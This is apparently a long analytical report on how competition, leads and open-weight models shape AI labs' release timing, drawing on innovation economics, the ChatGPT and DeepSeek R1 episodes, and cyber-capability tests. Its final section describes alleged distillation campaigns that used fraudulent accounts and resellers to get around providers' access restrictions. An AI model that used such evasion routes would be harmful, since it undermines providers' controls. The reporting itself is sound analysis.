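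In this version, competition nearly always speeds up growth. The exceptions need steps far too large to fit the data on growth and research spending. A little copying usually speeds up growth because it brings the firms level again, but a lot slows growth by removing the reward for getting ahead. The simpler 2005 model behaves the same way. With full competition and π = 0.5, raising the copying rate h from 0.3 to 1 increases innovation from 0.79 to 0.93 per period, but raising h further to 2 lowers it to 0.76.

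These results assume a laggard can close any gap with a single success. When Aghion and colleagues made large gaps harder to close, laggards did less research but leaders did more, because each extra step delayed the rival further. So a long lead can make a leader work harder if it lets the leader move out of reach.

The result most relevant to AI releases is in a short remark at the end of the same paper. In the main model, a firm uses every innovation as soon as it succeeds. In the remark, a leader can instead shelve an innovation so that its rival can't learn how it works by examining the product. A rival that catches up then reaches only the best technology the leader has put on the market, rather than the best the leader has. In numerical calculations, shelving was sometimes the leader's best choice, but never when its latest innovation put it only one step ahead.

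This fits both halves of the common argument. A firm one step ahead that shelves that step has nothing to sell that its rival lacks, while a firm two steps ahead can sell one and keep the other in reserve. But the remark gives no figures for how large a lead must be or how often shelving benefits the leader. It also covers only one benefit of shelving, that rivals learn less. An AI lab can also use an unreleased model in its own research.

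A leader has even more freedom if its rival gives up. Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in the same decade, modelled races for a single patent in which even a small lead can make the rival quit. Suppose the patent is worth 10, each step towards it costs 3 and takes a month, and one company needs two more steps while the other needs three. The leader will certainly finish, because its remaining cost of 6 is less than the prize. The other company would spend its money and get nothing, so it quits at once, although it is only a month behind, and the leader can then take its time.

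This outcome depends on the loser getting nothing and on the leader seeing its rival's progress early enough to respond. Neither condition fully holds for AI labs. A lab in second place can still sell its model, and it can develop a better one without its rivals knowing. A small public lead is therefore unlikely to make a serious rival stop, although a private lead too large to close might.

### Evidence from British and American industry

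Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted U on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, so an industry where prices just cover costs scores 1.

Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, which is a profit margin of about 5%, and then fell. Innovation can change profit margins, so the study also used policy changes that altered competition independently of innovation, such as privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and the curve hardly changed. Research spending followed the same curve in a smaller sample, but the result was not statistically significant.

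Two other predictions of the model held. Productivity differed more between companies in the more competitive industries, as expected if competition shortens ties, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where companies were closer together.

The model may explain the direction of the relationship, but something else must account for much of its strength. On the fitted curve, an industry with a 1% margin produces about 31% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 13% margin produces about 70% fewer. The model can't produce a fall of more than about 9% if the industries differ only in competition.

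The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), after two of the paper's authors won the Nobel prize. He replaced the original curve with one that could rise and then level off instead of falling, but still found a rise followed by a fall, with a probability of over 99%. His result, like the original, depends on assuming that every industry follows the same curve. He also remained concerned about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition.

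Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a different pattern among publicly traded manufacturers in the United States, where more competition went with slightly less innovation and there was no inverted U. He used changes in exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition, since a strong dollar makes foreign goods cheaper regardless of what American companies are inventing.

Hashmi reconciles the British and American results by modifying the 2005 model and assuming that British companies were more often neck and neck than American ones, an assumption his data support. If American industries usually had a clear leader, competition would mainly have discouraged the laggards. He adds that differences in the data and samples may also explain the results. His explanation is plausible, but a model that can fit both a hump in one country and a decline in another is hard to prove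 wrong with this kind of evidence.

The American result is a reason not to assume that more competition will speed up AI research. None of these studies establishes how a lead affects releases, because they compare industries by profit margin and count patents rather than product launches.

### The laboratory race

An experiment avoids one of these problems because the experimenter sets the amount of competition directly. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments for *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. Players paid for research, and each success moved their technology up one step. The treatments varied how much players earned when their technology was level, with lower earnings meaning stronger competition, as in the 2005 model.

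Stronger competition led level players to invest significantly more in research. It led players who were behind to invest less, especially when the game had a short time horizon. The difference between horizons makes sense, because a player who has caught up needs time to take the lead. If the game is about to end, catching up is worth only what level players earn, which strong competition has reduced. Players were also level for less of the game when competition was stronger.

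All three results agree with the step-by-step models. They are good evidence that people respond to these incentives when they know the payoffs and can see who is ahead, but AI labs have to guess at both.

The time horizon may still matter for AI. A trailing lab that expects the race to last for years has reason to catch up, even if drawing level earns it little, because it may lead later. It has less reason to keep trying if its investors expect one company to win soon.

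### Intel without AMD

Personal computer processors are a closer comparison to AI models. Intel and AMD sold 95% of them, benchmark tests measured their speed, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses data from 1993 to 2004 to estimate how fast processors would have improved if AMD had never existed.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, customers decide each quarter whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have, knowing that later ones will be faster and cheaper. Intel and AMD choose their prices and research spending. A research success makes a company's processor 20% faster in the next quarter, and the company that is behind succeeds more easily because it can learn from the leader. Goettler and Gordon chose the values of seven parameters so that simulations came close to 15 facts about the real industry,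 including average prices, research spending and how often each company improved its product. They then removed AMD and ran the simulations again.

The fastest processor improved in 59.9% of quarters with AMD in the market and would have improved in 62.4% without it, which is 4.2% more often. At 20% per improvement, speeds would have grown by about 58% a year instead of about 55%. Intel alone would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together. But it would also have charged about 50% more, leaving customers $12 billion a year worse off despite the faster progress.

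The explanation is that processors do not wear out, and 82% of the computers sold in 2004 replaced older ones. A customer who already has an Intel processor buys another only if the new one is enough of an improvement, so Intel has to compete with its own past sales even if it has no rival. A monopolist can also charge more for each upgrade, which makes research more profitable.

A stronger rival would have slowed progress further. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with an exact copy of Intel in their model, the fastest processor improved in only 50.1% of quarters, because price competition left both companies with little return on their research. The escape-competition effect alone would have had the opposite result.

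The 4.2% difference is small and hard to estimate, especially since the data contain no period without AMD. The result also reverses if companies ignore the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand, if many more customers are buying their first computer, or if customers care much more about speed and less about price. In each of these cases, two companies innovate slightly more than one. Goettler and Gordon therefore show that a leader doesn't necessarily slow down when its rival is removed, but not that it generally speeds up.

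They also simulated a market in which Intel shuts AMD out of some sales, as AMD accused it of doing before Intel paid $1.25 billion to settle in 2009. In the simulation, innovation was fastest when Intel shut AMD out of half the market. Customers did best when Intel shut AMD out of 40% of it, because faster improvement then slightly outweighed higher prices.

### How the leader responds when its rival gets closer

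In the same model, if the companies learn from each other as much as Goettler and Gordon estimate, a leader does more research when it is far ahead and less as its rival approaches. It has less reason to defend first place because it could soon regain it. The actual data show the same pattern, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance.

If the laggard can't learn from the leader, the pattern reverses. Both companies begin with a burst of research. The leader works hardest when its rival is one step behind, and the rival gives up when it is seven steps behind, by which point the leader's processor is about 3.6 times as fast. The leader then slows down, as in the patent races. Over the whole simulation, two equal companies innovate less than they would if they could learn from each other, because the intense early race does not last.

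With 40% of the estimated learning, two equal companies innovate 11% more than a monopolist. At that level, a lead lasts long enough to be worth winning, but the laggard can still catch up. The step-by-step models predict the same thing about copying, although the two kinds of model give different predictions for how a leader behaves when its rival is close.

The spread of ideas between AI labs therefore affects a leader's decisions about release and research, as well as how long its lead lasts. If rivals can quickly copy what they see in a released model, a leader that keeps the model internal loses sales but may stay ahead for longer. A release does less to shrink the lead when rivals can't copy the model, and the leader can also slow its research once they give up.

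### Why AI subscriptions are different

Most customers of an AI lab do not own the model they use, so they have to keep paying. Intel earned nothing more from a customer who bought a processor in 1998 until that customer upgraded, but a subscriber who pays $20 a month for an older AI model brings in $20 every month, even if the lab never improves it. If the lab has no rivals, a better model that lets it charge $22 adds only $2 a month. This is the replacement effect again, and it gives a lab with no close rival less reason to improve its product than Intel would have had.

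This difference affects releases as well as research. Intel could sell upgrades only by releasing better processors, so it would have had to keep releasing them even without AMD. An AI lab could keep collecting subscriptions for its old model while using a stronger one internally. In this respect, a long lead would reduce release pressure more for an AI lab than it would have for Intel.

Businesses can also be slow to move to a new model, because they may have to retest their software first. Computer owners are similarly reluctant to upgrade, but businesses keep paying the lab while they wait. A downloaded open-weight model is more like a processor, since its user can run it for years without paying its maker again.

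The processor model does not show whether competition would speed up or slow down AI research, because two of its results have opposite implications. One result is that competition is better for innovation when many customers are buying for the first time. A monopolist can sell these customers its existing product, so it depends less on upgrades, while two rivals have to compete for them. AI labs are still winning many new customers, so this result suggests that competition would speed up their research.

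But when Goettler and Gordon let processors lose value with age, by up to 20% a quarter, innovation fell faster with two companies than with one. Customers expected to use each processor for less time, so a better one was worth less to them and won its maker fewer sales from the rival. A subscription differs from a processor that wears out, because a subscriber can switch labs next month and the old lab then loses every later payment. The result therefore doesn't show that short-lived products always favour a monopolist.

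## ChatGPT and GPT-4: from withholding to racing

In August 2022 three companies each had a language model stronger than anything they offered to the public. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, Anthropic had the first version of Claude, and OpenAI had just finished training GPT-4. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by the end of March 2023 all three companies had opened a chatbot to outsiders. This episode is the best-known case of a rival's launch pushing companies to release what they had been holding back. However, most accounts of the companies' motives date from after ChatGPT had succeeded.

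### Google keeps LaMDA to itself

Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started a chatbot as a side project around 2018, and Google described it in a 2020 paper under the name Meena. His team asked for at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to former product manager Gaurav Nemade in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

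Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The two researchers asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, build it into Google Assistant and demonstrate it publicly. Executives refused each time. In late 2021 the two men left and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots the next year.

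Google considered a release again in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said the company dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy.

Before ChatGPT, Google publicly gave safety as its reason for withholding its chatbot. When it demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, two of its vice presidents wrote that minimizing the risks was their highest priority. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo's account of the meeting reports them saying that a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less, while a startup had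 little to lose.

Google also had search advertising to protect, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion of revenue in 2022. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a startup building similar technology, told New York Times reporters Grant and Metz that someone who gets a perfect answer won't click on any ads. This is the replacement effect, and it fits Google's behaviour, but the evidence that it drove the decision is thin. That evidence consists of Awadallah's remark, made as an outsider, and accounts from unnamed employees who said in 2023 that executives had worried about the search business as well as the company's reputation.

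A rival's chatbot removes only one of Google's two motives for holding back. If another company offers a good chatbot, people will click on fewer search ads whether or not Google releases its own, so Google no longer protects its ad revenue by waiting. But an embarrassing mistake would still hurt Google as much as before.

### Anthropic keeps the first Claude for research

Anthropic had no older product to protect, so the replacement effect gave it no reason to wait. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

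Anthropic treated its lead as the reason to wait, because a release would have raised the standard that other labs had to match. In the common argument, a long lead only makes it safe to wait. Both explanations imply that a larger lead makes a release less likely, but Anthropic's depends on the company's goals, and a lab that cared only about profit would not act on it.

Later accounts are more dramatic. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME article, Perrigo describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, weighed fame and fortune against the dangers of a release in the summer of 2022. In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, according to NDTV. These accounts agree with the 2023 statement, but they all rely on Anthropic's word, and none dates from 2022. The company was then about a year old and had roughly 50 employees, so it may also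 not have been ready to serve the public.

Amodei added in 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". If Anthropic believed this in 2022, it held Claude back even though it did not think it had a long lead.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, which OpenAI was still testing. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and that staff prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks. If the report is right, OpenAI released a chatbot earlier than it would have without rivals, in order to preempt them. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said OpenAI also wanted to collect user feedback for GPT-4.

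The fear seems to have been largely mistaken. Google had repeatedly refused to release LaMDA and Anthropic had decided to wait, but OpenAI could not see their plans.

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Google soon declared a "code red", an internal alarm. Grant and Metz obtained a memo and an audio recording showing that Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond to the threat. The memo and recording are better evidence than the later interviews because they date from those weeks.

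On February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. By its own account, Google had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, but it gave no sign of a breakthrough in those 68 days, and the main change was that a rival now had a popular product.

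Google opened Bard to the public in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. Google also became more secretive about its research. It began holding back AI papers until it had used their findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

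### GPT-4 stays in testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before release, although another edition gives eight. One reason for taking this time was OpenAI's concern that a race between labs would lower safety standards and speed up AI development.

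OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect such a race. They expected that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow it down. OpenAI did not wait the six months. It noted that recent launches, probably meaning ChatGPT, had shown that quiet publicity can do little to slow a race when people can easily try a new capability.

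In hindsight, OpenAI could have delayed GPT-4 by six months without losing first place. A September 2023 launch would still have come more than five months before Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, assuming the delay would not have changed how fast rivals worked. But OpenAI could not have known how long its lead would last, and it would have lost six months of sales.

The seven months of testing also show that the competitive pressure to release had a limit. OpenAI responded to the threat of a rival chatbot by releasing ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, while it continued testing GPT-4. A lab with several models can therefore compete publicly without releasing its best one.

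### The preemption game

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard theory of such races. Two companies can each adopt a new technology. Both would rather wait, because the technology improves or gets cheaper, but whoever adopts first earns more. If one plans to move in June, the other gains by moving in May, which gives the first a reason to move in April. The dates stop getting earlier when the first adopter would have to move so early, and at such a high cost, that it would earn only as much as the second. This is the "rent equalization" of the title.

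Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if going first brings only a small gain, both companies can wait and adopt together at a late date. In mid-2022, the three companies with unreleased models looked a little like this, although nothing suggests that they were deliberately waiting for one another.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an unrefereed preprint, applies the theory to AI labs. After t months of development a model has quality

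1 − e^(−gt),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The first lab to release gets a share a of the market and the second gets the rest. A lab earns its share times the quality of its model at release, discounted at a rate r for each month it waited. Each lab releases only once.

The following numbers are illustrative and not Qi's. Let g be 0.1 and r be 0.02 a month, and let the first lab get 60% of the market.

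A lab with no rival should wait as long as its model's quality grows by more than 2% a month, because 2% is what a month's delay costs it. That growth falls to 2% at

t = (1/g) × ln((g + r)/r) = 10 × ln 6 ≈ 17.9 months.

By then quality has reached 0.83, and the whole market is worth 0.582 after discounting.

If the lab has a rival that started on the same day, whichever lab releases second has no reason to hurry after the first release, so it waits until 17.9 months and earns 0.4 × 0.582, or 0.233. The first lab earns 0.6 × e^(−0.02t) × (1 − e^(−0.1t)), which reaches 0.233 at about 5.7 months. Each lab would rather be second before that date and first after it, so the first release comes then, with a quality of 0.44 instead of 0.83. Each lab earns a fifth less than the 0.291 it would have earned if the two could have agreed to wait until 17.9 months and split the market.

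Qi states that both labs release at the early date, but this contradicts the paper's own algebra, in which the second lab waits. If both released at 5.7 months and split the market, each would earn 0.194, but either could earn 0.233 by waiting until 17.9 months. Under the algebra, the two launches are therefore about a year apart. Qi nevertheless treats launches within days of each other as evidence for the model.

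In reality, Google and Anthropic followed ChatGPT within four months. A likely reason is that labs release repeatedly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and 104 days later released GPT-4, so launching early did not commit it to selling a weak model for long. If a lab can replace its product every few months, it loses much less by releasing early than Qi assumes, and even a lab without rivals might not wait 17.9 months.

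The assumed market shares also exaggerate the pressure to release. In Qi's model, a lab that releases even one day earlier gets the full 60% of the market. A lab therefore always gains by releasing a day before a rival that is waiting, which rules out the calmer outcome that Fudenberg and Tirole found.

### What a head start changes

Qi's main model has two equal labs, but it is easy to extend to a lab with a lead. Suppose one lab started h months before its rival and both improve at the same speed. The rival prefers going first only once it has spent 5.7 months on development, which is 5.7 + h months after the leader began. The leader has to release just before then, but it never wants to wait longer than 17.9 months. So

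leader's release date = the smaller of 17.9 and 5.7 + h.

Each extra month of lead lets the leader wait one month longer to release, until the lead reaches about 12 months. Beyond that, the rival no longer affects the release date. A lab with a three-month lead, which is typical of the public leads since GPT-4, would release after 8.7 months of work, less than half the time it would take if it had no rival.

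The first months of a lead are worth the most, because quality improves fastest early on. A six-month lead gives the leader about 80% of the extra earnings that a 12-month lead would.

The 12-month figure depends on the invented numbers. The next table keeps g and r the same and varies the share that the first lab gets.

| Share of the first lab | First release with an equal rival (months) | Lead at which the pressure disappears (months) |
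|---|---|---|
| 51% | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| 55% | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 12.2 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 17.2 |

Even a tiny advantage to the first lab brings the release forward by months, because a lab loses very little by releasing somewhat before its ideal date, and a slightly larger share makes up for the loss. Faster progress shortens the lead needed to remove the pressure to release early. If the first lab gets a 60% share and g doubles to 0.2, the pressure disappears at a lead of 8.4 months.

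Qi reaches the opposite conclusion about unequal labs, that the faster lab feels more pressure than it would against an equal. This result depends on a condition that compares what the faster lab earns by going first with what the slower lab earns by going second, but no lab ever chooses between those two amounts. A faster lab can wait until just before the slower one would go first, so being faster gives it more time. In the patent races that Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a small lead can make the slower competitor quit. It would not make the slower AI lab quit, because the second lab still gets 40% of the market.

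Doubt about a rival can also delay a release. At 5.7 months a lab earns the same whether it goes first or second, so it loses nothing by waiting a little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival can't build such a model without seeing one first. A lab that waits then expects to earn about 0.245 instead of 0.233, because it may have all the time it wants. With doubts of this kind, 5.7 months is the earliest likely release date, and the expected date is later. Google may well have doubted that anybody else would launch a serious chatbot, until ChatGPT removed that doubt.

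According to Qi, more rivals should bring the release forward. If there are three labs and the two followers share the remaining 40%, the first release would come at about 2.3 months. This assumes the first lab still gets 60% however many rivals it has. Fudenberg and Tirole also warn that their result for two companies does not generally hold for more than two, so Qi's extension to three labs needs more support than the paper provides.

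### How much coming first has been worth

ChatGPT seemed likely to create a winner-take-all market, in which the first lab's share is close to 100%. According to Quartz, ChatGPT's early success convinced Silicon Valley that being first would bring large rewards.

Three years later, however, Quartz wrote in November 2025 that the lead had changed hands so often that the race resembled musical chairs. In *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (December 2, 2025), Goldman reported that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red", as Google had once done in response to ChatGPT. According to Qi, Altman moved resources away from planned products to respond, which suggests that being first had not secured OpenAI's customers. Anthropic had given up its chance to be first, but according to Fortune it had become one of the leading rivals to OpenAI and Google.

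ChatGPT did keep one advantage from its early start. Fortune noted that Claude was still less well known. The rivals that caught up were also unusually well placed, because Google's Assistant already had more than 500 million monthly users and Anthropic had trained its model before ChatGPT appeared. Strong companies could therefore recover from launching second, but a weaker company might not have.

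Changes at the top of the rankings are only indirect evidence, because customers don't necessarily switch when another lab takes the lead. Better evidence would be the number of customers who switch labs each year and the number who pay several at once. In Qi's model, the second lab gets only the part of the market that the first hasn't taken. But if a business pays for both ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic has gained a customer without OpenAI losing one, and being first is worth less than one would infer from OpenAI's number of users.

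Pichai similarly wrote to his staff in February 2023 that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market. He had an obvious reason to say so, because Google was publicly behind at the time, but the next three years largely supported his point.

A market that is not winner-take-all can still produce a race. In the example above, a first-mover share of 55% is enough to bring the first release forward by more than nine months, and a lab would need a lead of nearly ten months to ignore its rival. Labs also act on the share they expect. If they believe in 2022 that the first chatbot will take nearly the whole market, they will hurry, even if that belief proves wrong by 2025.

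## DeepSeek R1 and the limit set by open-weight models

Google and Anthropic answered ChatGPT with chatbots they controlled and could charge for. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave its best model away instead. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek (2025) claimed it performed as well as OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download it, sell it or train other models on its outputs. Epoch AI agreed that R1 was on par with o1 on benchmarks. R1 came out only 46 days after OpenAI launched the full version of o1.

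DeepSeek also sold access to R1 over the internet. It charged $0.55 per million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) that a customer sent and $2.19 per million that R1 produced. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

Stock markets fell on Monday, January 27, as investors reacted to R1's popularity. That night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a welcome to the new competitor and added "we will pull up some releases" (quoted in Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025). Labs rarely acknowledge so openly that a rival has changed their release dates. But OpenAI's actions over the next seven months only partly support the statement.

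### What OpenAI had already planned

OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on schedule four days after Altman's post. It had announced the model on December 20 for release around the end of January, and on January 17 Altman said it was a couple of weeks away. DeepSeek may have influenced who got it, because three days after R1's release Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get it too. OpenAI priced o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, far below o1 and about twice the price of R1. It had presented o3-mini as a cheap model from the start, so R1 was not the only reason for the low price.

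BGR guessed that Altman's post referred to o3, the larger model that OpenAI had also announced in December. OpenAI used a version of o3 in a research tool from February 2, but released the model itself only on April 16, 117 days after announcing it. Between those dates, Altman said that o3 would not get its own release. OpenAI's strongest model therefore came out later than planned.

OpenAI's clearest response to DeepSeek was a smaller one, showing users more of its models' reasoning. It had hidden most of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, while R1 showed all of its own. On January 31 Altman promised to show users more and credited R1 with changing OpenAI's mind, and the company made the change within a week.

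Altman also said that day that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not a priority. In March he announced an open-weight model. OpenAI postponed it in June and again in July, then released two models, called gpt-oss, on August 5. R1 very likely influenced this decision, but OpenAI was not in much of a hurry, since it took more than six months to respond.

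OpenAI also gave away little when it released gpt-oss. Epoch AI scores the larger gpt-oss model at 140.8, just below the six-month-old o3-mini at 141.6. Alibaba's Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached 145.8 eleven days before gpt-oss came out. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, and kept its weights private.

OpenAI's June 2025 price cut for o3 is harder to attribute to DeepSeek, because running costs had fallen and Google was a closer competitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within a point of o3 on Epoch AI's index and cost less than o3 had at launch, while DeepSeek's updated R1 was five points behind.

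### How far behind open-weight models are

The sooner open models catch up with a closed lab, the less time the lab has to charge much more than the price of an open model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since 2023, or about 7 points on its index. Since January 2026 the lag has been four months, or 8 points.

Measuring the lag in months can make open models look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Similarly, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress, since the top score has been rising by 14 points a year.

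The lag also varies by field. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in this field at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

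More recent results point to the longer end of that range. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached on a cyber index six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag was about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Open models tend to lag further on tests whose questions have never been published, which suggests that scores on public tests overstate their abilities.

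Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and GLM-5.3 were among the leading open-weight models in autumn 2026. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, had lost ground with Llama 4 in April 2025. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at finding and exploiting software flaws. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

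### The price floor

When a model's weights are free, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These companies all sell the same product, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. A lab with an equally good closed model can charge only a little more, for convenience, support or a trusted brand. To earn a larger margin, it needs a model that can do things the free ones can't.

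An open-weight rival constrains a lab's prices more than a closed one does. Two closed labs may both keep their prices high, and either can withdraw a model, but DeepSeek could not withdraw R1 once people had downloaded it.

Hosting companies matter because few customers can run the largest open models themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, according to the unrefereed preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). By contrast, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights.

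An example with invented numbers shows how much money a lab can lose by delaying a release. A lab finishes a model four months ahead of the best open one. If it released the model that day, it would at first earn $80 million a month above running costs, and that margin would fall steadily to zero as the open models caught up.

- Released at once, the model earns an average of $40 million a month for four months, or $160 million.
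- Held for two months, it starts at $40 million a month and averages $20 million for the remaining two, or $40 million in total.
- Held for four months, it earns nothing.

Waiting two months, half the period, costs three quarters of the earnings because the model earns most when it is furthest ahead. If customers instead paid the full $80 million a month until the open models caught up, the lab would earn $320 million by releasing immediately, half that by waiting two months, and nothing by waiting four. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to wait, open-weight labs would still limit how long they could do so without losing sales.

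Real prices don't fall this neatly. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, so Anthropic was still charging about two and a half times as much after an open model had caught up on those tasks. AISI used list prices, and customers may have been paying for Opus's strengths in other work. OpenAI also charged more for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, although open models were only months behind. Open models evidently push down the prices of older closed models more than those of the newest ones, which is also why a lab loses by delaying a release until its newest model is no longer ahead.

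The pressure from open-weight models may be growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks, including programming, that earn Anthropic its money. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but it would help explain why R1 did so little to speed up OpenAI's releases.

A lab can still profit from publishing its weights. Commey lists reasons such as winning users, setting a technical standard and reducing what a competitor can charge. These reasons apply most to a lab that is behind, because it could not have charged much for its model anyway. The leader gives up the most by publishing, which fits with OpenAI giving away gpt-oss but selling GPT-5.

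### Distillation and the cost of a release

Releasing a model can help open-weight labs catch up faster, because they can distil it by training their own models on its answers. The example leaves this out, since it assumes that they catch up at the same speed whatever the leader does. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 by training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. It claimed that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

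Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected new methods for evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI also described Chinese companies getting access through unauthorized resellers.

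Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Others were for it to grade answers, and a lab can use those grades to train a model by trial and error. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

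Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. It also watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this is accurate, at least one rival began copying a new model within a day of its release.

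In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of. On September 8 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

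DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims when Liu (2026) wrote *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, and none of the three labs Anthropic accused had responded when Mint published *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, gave the fullest reply. He told the state-run Global Times that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic was trying to hold back China's AI industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Critics in the West, who like Tian do not dispute that the accounts existed, point out that American labs trained their own models on other people's work without permission.

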